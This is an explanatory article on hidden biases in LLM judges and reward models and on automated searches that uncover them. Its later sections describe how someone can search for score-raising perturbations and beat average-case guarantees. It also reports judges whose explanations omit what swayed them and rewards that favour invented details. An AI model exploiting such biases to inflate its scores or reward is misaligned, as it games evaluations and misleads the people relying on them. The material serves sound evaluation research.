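# LLM Judges with Unknown Biases: How the Biases Are Found and What Can Be Guaranteed

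## How an LLM judge scores and what counts as a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades text, usually written by another language model. A developer gives it a question, one or more candidate answers and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score or a choice. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, reports that these counts work poorly on open-ended tasks, where a good answer may share few words with the reference. Human graders do better but cost more and take longer, and language models now do much of the grading.

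These judges' scores also change with things unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length, its layout or the name of its supposed author. Researchers have described many of these biases and can test for them. Biases that nobody has described yet are harder to deal with, because nobody knows which test to run.

### Scoring one answer or comparing two

Li and colleagues write a judge as a function R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where the C's are the candidate answers and R is the result. In pointwise judging, the judge gives a single candidate a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two candidates and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows it, declares a tie.

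Many prompts also contain a rubric, a list of criteria for the judge to apply. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) gives a typical way to turn a rubric into a score. For each criterion k, with weight wₖ, the judge answers yes (aₖ = 1) or no (aₖ = 0), and the score is the weighted average Σwₖaₖ / Σwₖ. If an answer meets two criteria with weights 3 and 1 but misses a third with weight 1, it scores 4/5, or 0.8. The rubric, or a set of correct labels where one exists, defines the quality the judge is supposed to measure, called the answer's merit.

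Some judges mix these formats. The judge in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) receives two answers together, grades each from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and returns the average difference between their grades. It then grades them again in the opposite order, and the two results are averaged to reduce any bias toward one position.

The choice of format affects the verdict. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge*, gave two small OpenAI judges pairs of good answers. When the judges scored the answers separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other on a ten-point scale. When the same judges were asked to choose between the answers, they often picked a winner anyway. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) reports that, under a fixed decoding rule, the format determines how often ties occur almost regardless of which model judges,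 though it compared only three judges.

### Rankings and rewards

Developers use judges mainly to rank models and to supply rewards for training. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of office-style projects, is a current example of ranking. It counts for 15% of the Intelligence Index, a model ranking from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judges check each submission against pass-or-fail rubric items. They also compare two models' submissions for the same task, once for the quality of the analysis and once for professional presentation. A statistical model combines the results into an Elo rating, as used in chess. For each verdict, the firm samples one judge from a panel of three, one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce judges' bias toward submissions from their own model family. This reduces the effect of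 a bias specific to one family, but not of a bias that all three judges share.

An LLM judge can also supply the rewards used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts toward the kind of answer that earned more. A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding, but it can't check an essay. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes how the company handles tasks that a program can't check. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model, a separate network that learns from human preferences to output a single number. Instead, the model being trained grades attempts itself using rubrics, and training improves its judging along with its answers. DeepSeek claims that this arrangement scores answers very robustly. But because the same network writes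 and grades the answers, a feature it tends both to produce and to reward could earn reward even if it doesn't make the answers better.

Besides DeepSeek, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among production systems with rubric-like criteria in their training or data pipelines, though it adds that the documentation is often only partial. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the quality of the judge as the drawback of rubric rewards. A biased judge misleads people who read its rankings, and when its scores are used as rewards, training also pushes the model toward whatever the judge scores too highly.

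### The definition, and one example

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a formal definition of bias. Let x be the judge's input (a question and an answer inside a prompt) and s(x) the score. Let T be a perturbation, meaning a change to the input that leaves merit as it was. An unbiased judge satisfies

E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

where E stands for the expected value, the average that many runs would approach. A systematic gap between the two sides is a bias.

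*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li et al., 2025) reports a different definition: bias is the tendency of judgments to differ after a "bias-related" change to the answer or the judge's instructions. To apply this definition, one must already know which changes are bias-related. The formula requires only that merit stay the same, so it also covers biases nobody has thought of.

For example, two answers might explain in the same words that leaves look green because chlorophyll absorbs mostly red and blue light and reflects more of the green. One is a plain paragraph, and the other has a heading, bold type and bullet points. They have equal merit under a rubric that covers accuracy and completeness. If a pointwise judge gives the paragraph an average of 7.2 over many runs and the bulleted version 7.8, its bias is +0.6 points in favour of the formatting. A pairwise judge should call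 a tie, or at least choose each version equally often. If it picks the bulleted version in 80% of runs, the paragraph in 10% and a tie in the rest, its bias towards the formatting is 0.80 − 0.10 = +0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran this kind of test on five judges, using pairs with the same content in markdown (simple markup for headings, bold type and lists) and in plain prose. On the −1 to 1 scale, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in today's judges.

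Some preference for markdown may be reasonable because it may be easier to read. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they chose markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five LLM judges. With so few pairs, 57% is hard to tell from an even split. The gap between 57% and 73% is also too small to show much about whether LLM judges favor markdown more than people do, but the gap between 57% and 97% is large enough.

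The objection does point to the hard part of the definition, which is deciding whether T leaves merit unchanged. Xu and colleagues require only that T preserve an answer's facts and logic, but a rubric may reward more than that. AA-Briefcase scores presentation separately, so a layout change that would leave merit unchanged under the leaf rubric changes it under AA-Briefcase.

### Equal treatment, whoever the author

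Fairness here means treating answers of equal merit equally, regardless of who wrote them or how they are presented. Xu and colleagues tested the part about authorship by adding cues without changing the answer itself. For instance, they put "GPT-2:" in front of it, attributed it to an extremist, or added a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. All seven judges in the study gave lower scores on average across these and other unfavourable changes, some of which reworded the answer. The average drop ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B on a ten-point scale.

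Favourable cues had much less effect, and some lowered scores. When the answer came with a note containing the claim that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful, Llama-3.1-8B gave lower scores on all nine benchmarks in the study, the opposite of what common sense would predict.

An average can also hide a bias. Xu and colleagues had a model insert plausible academic citations into answers. Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by 0.21 points on biomedical questions and fell by 0.16 on a benchmark of social reasoning, but the mean shift across all nine benchmarks was only about 0.02. Some measures therefore square the shifts before averaging them, so that rises and falls can't cancel.

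### Noise and plain error

A judge can give different verdicts on the same input. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that Qwen 3, its most consistent judge on the MT-Bench benchmark, gave the same judgment in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and measured the share of verdicts that went against the majority. This "flip rate" averaged 13.6%, with many questions near zero and one at 56%. Some of the flips may come from a preference for one position rather than from chance, because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the answers between runs.

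Repeating a judgment and combining the results reduces random variation but not bias. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time on average. But if a judge overrates bullet points by 0.6, the average of a thousand runs will still be about 0.6 too high. Random variation can still matter for a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had one judge score the same material ten times. The resulting confidence intervals were narrow, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

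Inaccuracy is also separate from bias. A judge that gives every answer a 5 satisfies the formula for every possible T but is useless. A judge can also agree well with correct labels on ordinary answers and still change its verdict when someone adds a flattering detail to the worse answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) therefore reports accuracy on unmodified data separately from susceptibility to 12 biases, and finds that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet are still highly susceptible to several of them.

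Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) also separate bias from correctness in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*. They measure how far a judge is from its own "ideal judgment", the scores it would have given without unwanted bias. They state that this ideal need not be correct, so a judge can meet their guarantee against bias and still be wrong about merit.

### What a "bias direction" can refer to

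Papers on LLM judges use the terms "bias direction" and "bias vector" for more than one kind of object. Sometimes the term refers to a change in the input text, such as turning prose into bullet points, which anyone who can edit an answer can apply.

Feuer and colleagues measure how a judge's scores change when its input is perturbed. They treat the judge as a function f that takes a whole batch of questions and answers, D, and returns a list of scores. If a perturbed batch D′ changes the scores of three answers from (7, 6, 8) to (8, 6, 9), the displacement f(D′) − f(D) is (1, 0, 1), a vector of length √2, or about 1.4. In their experiments, the list has 500 entries, one for each question of a benchmark. The displacement shows which scores changed and by how much, but not what caused the change.

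Xu and colleagues studied bias through the judge's activations, the list of numbers that each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. They subtracted the activations for a clean input from those for its biased version, and combined these differences over many examples to get a direction in activation space. They tested such directions for three biases that lower scores. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations for a clean input lowered the score as the bias would, and subtracting it from the activations for a biased input restored the score to near its original level. Random vectors of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect. Finding such a direction requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who pays for a commercial judge by the query does not have.

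An edit to the judge's input may leave every score unchanged, and two unrelated edits may change the scores in the same way. We therefore can't identify the responsible edits from a bound on how much the scores change, or predict the size of the change from a list of edits.

### Biases without a name

A named bias is one that somebody has described and can test for, such as a preference for longer answers. An unknown bias is one that nobody has described yet, though its effect may still be measurable. Suppose a program rewrites each answer in twenty ways, people confirm that the rewrites are as good as the originals, and the judge's scores shift by far more than they do across repeated runs on the same text. The cause might be sentence length, a certain opening word, or a mixture that no person would think to describe. Feuer and colleagues write about such bias sources, which people can measure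 but not explain, and they run the judge five times on unchanged input to measure the noise separately. This method misses the effect of any feature that the rewrites don't vary, such as an opening word that the program never produces.

An adversarially discovered bias is found by searching for inputs that raise an answer's score without making the answer better. The searcher may be a researcher using an algorithm or someone who benefits from a higher score. The search can find a phrase that works without revealing why. Once someone identifies the pattern and publishes it, it becomes a named bias that others can test for.

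Which kind of guarantee is useful also depends on how the inputs are produced. An average-case guarantee covers the typical effect of changes generated by a random procedure, while a worst-case guarantee must hold for every change the rules allow. If 999 of 1,000 rewrites of an answer leave its score unchanged and one raises it by 5 points, the root-mean-square shift (the square root of the average squared shift) is about 0.16, while the worst case is 5. The 0.16 figure is a fair summary for a developer whose inputs vary by accident, but someone who finds the one rewrite that raises the score gains 5 points every time they submit it.

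Feuer and colleagues based their guarantee, average bias-boundedness, on the average case. They argue that a worst-case bound would have to allow for shifts as large as the whole scoring scale, and that whoever runs an evaluation usually controls both the judge and the setting. Assuming such control is reasonable for a benchmark with a fixed set of answers, but much less so when the judge's score is used as a reward in training, because the model being trained supplies the answers and training favours whatever scores well. What can be guaranteed about a judge when nobody can list its biases, and does the guarantee still hold once somebody chooses the inputs with the score in mind?

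## How automated searches find biases nobody had listed

Most studies of judge bias test for a bias that a researcher already suspects. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) point out in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* that this leaves open how to discover other biases. In 2026 several groups published automated searches, in which a language model or a statistical method proposes candidate biases. These searches have found preferences that few people would have thought to test for, such as one for triple spaces between words. Some of their other findings are doubtful, because the searches differ greatly in how much evidence they require before accepting a candidate.

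### Why users don't know a judge's biases

Some preferences come from training data that the judge's users never see. Developers usually make a reward model by training a general language model further on human preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading open-weight reward models (those whose parameters anyone can download). They found that the values these models favour differ with the language model each started from. A developer who checks the preference data carefully can therefore still end up with a reward model whose preferences those data don't explain.

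Other preferences appear only on one kind of question. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models. On a broad mix of prompts, the model favoured bold type but none of the six other formatting features they tried. On requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. This preference may be reasonable, since a list may well suit a how-to guide, but an audit on the broad mix would have missed it.

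A judge's written explanations often leave out what influenced its choice. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) gave six judges pairs of answers, with one answer labelled as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels. The swap shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on creative writing, but neither judge's explanations mentioned the dates. A date might matter for a factual answer, since old science can be wrong, but it is a weaker reason to prefer one story over another. Gemma 3 27B's explanations mentioned the dates 46% of the time on factual questions and never on creative writing, where the swap still shifted its choices by 31 points. All six judges are older models, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

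### How BiasScope works

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger "teacher" model to search repeatedly for a judge's biases, starting from a library of seven known ones. Six are preferences related to an answer's length, its position, its emotional tone, its appeals to authority, the name of the model behind it, and a label marking it as a revised version. The seventh is a tendency to overlook faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct.

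The search runs on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. For each prompt, the teacher (Qwen2.5-72B in the main experiments) picks a random bias from the library and rewrites the worse answer to show that bias, without making the answer right. It might add an appeal to leading experts to a wrong solution. The judge then compares the two answers and explains its choice.

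The loop keeps only the pairs on which the judge picked the worse answer. For each one, it asks the judge to explain its reasoning in more depth, because an explanation built on an error may reveal more of what went wrong. Asking for deeper explanations raised the number of biases found from 25 to 27 for one judge and from 43 to 48 for another. The teacher reads the answers and explanations and names the bias it sees in each case. It then compares the names two at a time, merges those that mean the same thing and drops any already in the library.

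Each remaining candidate faces a test on a different dataset, JudgeBench. It contains 620 pairs of answers to questions in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and in each pair one answer is objectively correct and the other subtly wrong. For a candidate bias b, the teacher rewrites all the wrong answers to display b. If Err(D) is the judge's error rate on the original pairs and Err(D_b) its error rate on the rewritten ones, the candidate enters the library whenever

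Err(D_b) > Err(D).

The enlarged library supplies the biases for the next round. Lai and colleagues ran at most four rounds, and by the end they were finding few new biases in most judges.

| Judge | Error on original pairs | Validated biases | Average error on rewritten pairs | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 48 | 53.1% | 4.5 |
| InternLM3-8B | 45.3% | 19 | 50.7% | 5.4 |
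| Mistral-7B | 43.9% | 41 | 51.2% | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 27 | 48.1% | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 29 | 52.5% | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 19 | 47.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.9% | 14 | 42.7% | 5.8 |

The average rise across the seven judges was 6.9 points. It was largest in mathematics, at 11.1 points, although the judges had made the fewest errors there on the original pairs. The new biases include preferences for novelty, for answers that repeat the source text exactly and for hands-on examples. Lai and colleagues used small open models for all seven judges because running the whole loop on commercial judges would have cost too much.

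### What the controls rule out

A rewrite might turn a wrong answer into a right one, and the judge would then be correct to choose it. Lai and colleagues had another model, GPT-OSS-120B, check whether the two answers in each pair reached the same result. The results matched in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This difference of 1.9 points is too small to explain the average rise of 6.9 points in the error rate, but it could explain the effect of a bias that raised the rate by only one point.

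Length is a more serious concern, because the rewritten answers were longer. On RewardBench, rewriting raised the error rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 24.9% to 46.4% and that of Mistral-7B from 34.7% to 54.7%. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length, the error rates fell to 27.9% and 36.1%, an average of 2.2 points above the original rates. Shortening the answers therefore removed about nine tenths of the increase, though Lai and colleagues conclude that length isn't the key to it.

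That comparison is also somewhat unfair to BiasScope, because cutting an answer short damages it and may remove the passage that carried the bias. A better baseline is answers that the teacher rewrote to exploit only the length bias and that the researchers then cut in the same way. Those gave error rates of 24.6% and 29.9%. The other biases add about 3 points to that baseline for Llama and 6 for Mistral.

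The teacher could also introduce biases of its own. Lai and colleagues reason that a weaker teacher should then produce more false findings. Instead, their search validated 19 biases in Llama-3.1-8B with GPT-OSS-120B as the teacher and 9 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. Rewrites by the smaller teacher still raised error rates by an average of 6.3 points across two judges. This is some evidence that the effects don't come from a poor teacher. But the main experiments, with Qwen2.5-72B as the teacher, found 29 biases in the same Llama judge, so the count depends heavily on which model is the teacher.

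The number of biases found also depends on how much data the teacher is given. Lai and colleagues ran one round of the loop on a quarter, half, three quarters and all of RM-Bench, a set of about 9,000 examples. The number of biases found in Mistral-7B rose from 12 to 18, 20 and 27. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 11 to 21, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 14 to 22. They suggest that more data exposes a wider range of behaviour, which is plausible. But more data also includes more mistakes from which the teacher can propose biases, and some of those extra candidates may pass only because the test is lenient.

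### How many validated biases could be noise

The test is lenient because any rise in the error rate counts, however small. If a candidate bias has no real effect and rewriting the answers changes some of the judge's verdicts at random, the error rate will rise about as often as it falls, so roughly half of such candidates will pass.

Lai and colleagues report Qwen3-8B's results for each of the 14 validated biases. "Moral licensing" raised the error rate from 36.7% to 37.1%, or two or three of the 620 pairs, and "stereotype bias" raised it by 0.8 points, or about five pairs. The judge's error rate on the unchanged pairs varied between 36.6% and 37.1% from round to round, so the effect of moral licensing is smaller than the variation with no bias added.

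The other 12 can be checked with a rough calculation. With 620 pairs and an error rate near 37%, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is about 2.7 points, so a conventional one-sided test at the 5% level requires a rise of about 4.5 points. Five of the 14 biases fall short of that: moral licensing, stereotype bias, action bias, formatting bias and numerical bias. But the two runs use the same questions, so they aren't independent, and a paired test, which looks only at the verdicts that changed, could be more sensitive. If a rewrite changed only 62 verdicts, a rise of about 2.1 points would be enough, and only moral licensing and stereotype bias would fall short. So between two and five of the 14 could easily be noise.

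The threshold should be even stricter when a search tests many candidates, since about one in twenty candidates with no real effect will pass a 5% test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 14 independent comparisons, the required rise becomes about 7.4 points, and five biases meet it. Two of those five are "educational value bias" and "educational bias", which sound like the same thing. Another of the 14 is length bias, which was already in the starting library.

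Qwen2.5-1.5B has the most validated biases, 48, and its 48.6% error rate on the original pairs is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The corresponding 5% threshold is about 4.7 points, slightly more than the average rise of 4.5, so many of the 48 would probably fall below it. Noise alone can't account for all of them, because the average rise would be only about 2.3 points if every accepted candidate were useless. A list of 24 useless candidates averaging 2.3 points and 24 real biases averaging 6.7 would match the published 4.5, so on these assumptions up to about half could be noise.

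A judge that guesses may do even worse under this rule, because every candidate is compared with the same baseline. If a judge's true error rate is 50% but it happens to err on 48.6% of the original pairs, about three quarters of useless candidates would beat the baseline. This may help explain why the judge nearest to chance has the longest list of biases, but it isn't the whole explanation, because InternLM3-8B is the next nearest and has only 19. Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, that stronger models judge more stably and so have fewer biases to find. Both explanations fit the Qwen2.5 family, where the number of biases falls from 48 to 27 to 19 as the models get larger and more accurate.

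The biases listed for Qwen2.5-1.5B give further reason for doubt. They include both a "simplification bias" towards simpler explanations and a "complexity bias" towards more complex ones. A judge could have both on different questions, but both could also have passed by chance, because the test accepts any rise. "Algorithm misidentification bias" comes from a single case in which the judge mistook one method of finding prime numbers for another, which looks like an ordinary error. In a separate run, the teacher attributed speciesism to Mistral-7B after it judged an answer about whether a pufferfish could hold public office.

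There is better evidence that the biases are real as a group, though it doesn't show which individual biases are real. Lai and colleagues trained two judges on preference data in which the teacher model had rewritten the worse answers to display the discovered biases. On RewardBench, Mistral-7B's error rate fell from 14.3% to 13.3% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 21.5% to 20.3%, whereas training on the same data without the rewrites made both judges worse. Larger judges also do badly on JudgeBench-Pro, a test set the researchers made using ten of Qwen2.5-1.5B's biases, but they kept only examples that had already fooled another model.

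BiasScope also relies on the judge's explanations to suggest new biases. Marioriyad and colleagues found that a judge's explanations can omit what changed its verdict. The teacher also sees the answers and may notice the omitted factor there, but a bias the judge never mentions is presumably harder to find this way.

### Features that predict a judge's choices

Wedgwood and colleagues looked for differences between answers that predicted which one a judge would choose, without using the judge's explanations. They took 27,734 pairs of answers from three collections of human preferences and had three judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, choose between the answers in each pair. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would have obscured the effects of other differences.

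They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that is similar for similar texts. They then subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. Next, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. Because each pair uses so few features, each feature tends to stand for a recognisable difference, such as refusing a request rather than fulfilling it. The autoencoder was not given the judges' preferences.

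The features come without names, so GPT-5.1 wrote a description of each one from the five pairs in which it was strongest. A smaller model, GPT-5 mini, then chose which answer fitted the description better in 100 other pairs. The researchers counted a feature as interpretable if these choices matched its values more closely than chance would allow, after a Bonferroni correction. Of the 32 features, 18 passed, compared with 4 of 32 from an older technique, principal component analysis.

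To measure how much a feature matters, Wedgwood and colleagues fitted the model

P(first answer wins) = σ(α + βD + γx).

Here D is 1 if the feature is positive and 0 if it is negative, x is the difference in length between the answers, and σ turns any number into a probability. The feature's effect is the average of σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx), which is the average change in the first answer's chance of winning when the feature switches from negative to positive and the lengths stay the same. The method controls for length but not for other things that may accompany a feature, so it gives weaker evidence of cause than editing an answer and having it judged again.

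Some of the differences would be hard to guess. All three judges favoured answers that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes over answers that embrace flexibility and uncertainty, while the human raters leaned the other way. GPT-5.1 preferred answers from OpenAI models at a rate 12 percentage points higher than humans did. This looks like a preference for its own family, but part of it may concern refusals. In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 chose the OpenAI answer and humans didn't, the two answers differed on a feature related to fulfilling or refusing harmful requests.

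### What the readable features leave out

The readable features explain only a small part of the judges' choices. Wedgwood and colleagues measured prediction with the AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random case in which the first answer won higher than a random case in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The 32 autoencoder features, including 14 that nobody could interpret, reached 0.61 for GPT-5.1, 0.65 for Claude and 0.66 for Gemini.

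The researchers also trained a neural network directly on the judges' choices and extracted 32 features from its last hidden layer. These supervised features reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of the 32 were interpretable. The embeddings therefore contain much information about the judges' choices that the readable features miss. The readable method achieves less than half of the supervised method's improvement over guessing, which has an AUC of 0.5. Adding more features of the same type hardly helps. When the researchers trained an autoencoder with 128 features and kept the 32 most predictive, the AUC was still only 0.63 to 0.67.

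Some of the missing part may reflect merit rather than bias. The supervised network also received the prompt, so it could learn that a list suits one question and not another, while the autoencoder received only the difference between the answers. But an auditor who reads all 18 descriptions and finds them harmless still hasn't examined most of what predicts the verdicts. Features of the answers also can't show whether a judge prefers an answer because of its position. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer 61.2% of the time even though the order was random.

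### When a judge and people disagree

Wedgwood and colleagues looked especially for features on which judges and people differ. The judges agreed with the human raters about 70% of the time and with each other about 82% of the time. A difference from human preference can help locate a bias, but it isn't itself a bias by the definition used here, which compares scores with merit. The raters have biases too, and because the prompts with objective answers were removed, there are no correct labels to show whether the judges or the raters are right.

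As judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 favoured answers that fulfil harmful requests about six points less than human raters did. This is a bias against helpful answers if the rubric rewards only helpfulness, but if it also rewards safety, the models may be applying it better than the human raters did.

The researchers found larger disagreements in legal advice, where they compared GPT-5.1 with the preferences of Reddit users. The two agreed only about 30% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.1 was about 16 points more favourable to answers that clarify the facts or the formal process rather than suggest lawsuits or surveillance equipment. Reddit users often liked automated replies that pointed to outside resources, but GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured them. Popularity on a forum is a poor measure of legal quality, so these results don't show that GPT-5.1 is wrong, but a lawyer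 could use them to decide what to check.

A bias that LLM judges share with people is harder to notice. If both prefer confident prose, for example, comparing their preferences will show no difference, even if confidence has nothing to do with merit.

### Searching reward models by editing answers

Wang and colleagues went back to editing answers, but with a stricter test than BiasScope's. They define an attribute A, such as "contains a list", and have a language model make two versions of each answer, one with the attribute and one without, that are otherwise as similar as possible. The strength of a reward model's preference is the average difference in reward,

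R(A) = E[R(x, y with A) − R(x, y without A)],

where x is the prompt and y the answer. They call A a bias if R(A) is above zero while a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with A less than half the time. Claude stands in for human opinion here, so the search can't find a bias that Claude shares.

A language model looks at answers and their rewards and proposes attributes that seem to go with high scores. The researchers don't tell the model that they are looking for biases, so that it won't repeat the ones it has read about. The search then tests each attribute, keeps those that the reward model favors most and Claude favors least, asks a language model for variations on them, and repeats these steps with the variations.

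This process uncovered the preference for triple spaces. One sampled answer happened to contain a typo, which led to the candidate "contains typographical errors". Typos lowered Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 0.40 on average, and repeated words lowered it by 0.76. But the next variation, extra spacing between words, raised the reward by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41. Claude chose the triple-spaced version in only 3% of comparisons. The preference appeared on many conversational topics, but not all.

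Candidates then had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test on new prompts. Three different models made the edits, in case one of them introduced extra changes. Seventeen candidates passed this test and a manual check. Wang and colleagues then tested those on another set of prompts with a stricter threshold, and ten held up for both the reward model and Claude. Since 7 of the 17 filtered candidates failed on fresh data, a list of biases that only had to show some rise deserves considerable caution.

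A description that passes the test may still be too narrow. On questions about made-up events, the search found that Skywork-V2-8B gave higher scores to answers with a short quotation from a named official. The researchers suspected a more general bias toward invented details that aren't obviously false, so they wrote that attribute themselves and tested it. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while Claude chose the answers containing them only 16% of the time. A language model trained with this reward model could learn to make things up convincingly.

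Other searches of reward models have found both known and new biases. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five high-quality reward models and found that preferences for length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. It also found new biases towards the styles of particular models and towards certain answer orders. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspected biases from only 50 pairs scored by one reward model, including biases for prestigious-sounding language and for uncertainty expressed in numbers. Further training on data about these six improved three reward models on two tests of bias and left their general ability largely intact. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model as its own adversary to expose failures, again without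 a hand-prepared list of attributes.

### Factors a model doesn't mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, searched for factors that change a model's decision but don't appear in its reasoning. The models they tested decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, rather than grading answers. The method would work on judges too, since a pass-or-fail grade is also a yes-or-no decision on a written case.

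A language model reads 30 of the applications, without seeing the decisions, and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, it writes two versions of an application, one emphasising the factor and one removing it. The researchers then count how many decisions flip in each direction. If the factor has no effect, flips towards approval and rejection should be about equally common. McNemar's test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. With 60 flips one way and 30 the other, that probability is about 0.2%. Arcuschin and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of factors tested, and they discard a factor if the model making the decisions gives it as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped cases.

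In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection and a minor one in the approval, and didn't mention religion in either. Across 2,500 applications, a minority religion raised the approval rate by 3.7 percentage points.

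Across seven models, the search recovered preferences by gender and race that earlier researchers had found by hand, and it found others they hadn't tested. QwQ-32B's interview rate was 4 percentage points higher for candidates whose résumés showed Spanish ability, although the job description didn't mention languages. Gemma 3 27B's loan approval rate was 4.4 points higher for applications written in a formal tone. Arcuschin and colleagues call any systematic effect of this kind a "bias" and let the user decide whether the factor is legitimate.

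Their statistics are much stricter than BiasScope's but still open to question. Only 67% of the biases they report have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, which is surprising for effects that had already passed a stricter threshold. The edits are also a weak point, because changing one feature of an application can change others. A separate check for such side effects removed 42% of the candidate factors.

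### When a search finds nothing

Several of these groups tested how much their searches miss. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or disfavour certain factors without mentioning them in its reasoning. The search found 85% of these planted biases. It missed the rest because the tool that checks the reasoning mistook related financial terms for a mention of the factor. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, the search found a gender preference every time and a preference for good English four times.

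Wang and colleagues also planted biases, this time in a reward model, to see whether their search would suggest the right attribute. The search did best when the attribute appeared in some of the sampled answers, but not in nearly all or nearly none. Its first step can't propose an attribute that none of the samples contain, although later variations may introduce it by chance, as happened with triple spaces. In the main experiment, only 7 of the 20 topics produced any candidate that passed the filters, but Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the other 13 are free of bias.

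*UNMASK* (2026) searches the RewardBench 2 data for surface features that separate preferred from rejected answers, without testing any particular judge. In the safety section, the odds that an answer was the preferred one were up to 161 times higher if it contained an apologetic refusal. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features tested was significant. That section may have no surface feature that separates the answers, or it may have one that the search can't express.

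## What changes when someone searches for the bias on purpose

Researchers ran the searches described above to publish what they found, but someone who wants a higher score can search the same way, use whatever works and tell nobody. A guarantee about typical inputs gives little protection against this. For example, Feuer and colleagues' bound applies to a random perturbation and allows a small probability of failure, between 1% and 5% in their experiments. It doesn't cover someone who makes many draws and submits only the best one.

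### How repeated tries beat a small failure probability

Suppose a random perturbation breaks a bound with probability 1%. The probability that n independent tries all stay within the bound is 0.99ⁿ, so the probability that at least one breaks it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each independent try has a 1% chance of success, someone searching for the bias has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95% chance in 299. If the chance is 5% per try, the searcher succeeds at least once in 100 tries 99.4% of the time. The guarantee is still true for each try, but the searcher discards the tries that don't succeed.

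Real tries may not be independent. Similar variants tend to succeed or fail together, which lowers the chance that at least one works. But a searcher who uses each score to choose the next variant can do better than random draws. For n random draws, the probability of a break is at most n × 1%, even if the draws depend on each other. The guarantee therefore limits someone with five random draws to a 5% chance, but it sets no limit for someone with a hundred, because n × 1% is then 100%.

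The root-mean-square (RMS) shift can be small even when a perturbation occasionally raises the score a lot. If a perturbation raises the score by 5 points in 0.4% of draws and otherwise changes nothing, the RMS shift is only √(0.004 × 25), or about 0.32. Someone drawing at random needs 250 draws on average to find a case that works. If it works because of a general pattern that also raises the scores of other answers, the searcher can reuse that pattern without searching again.

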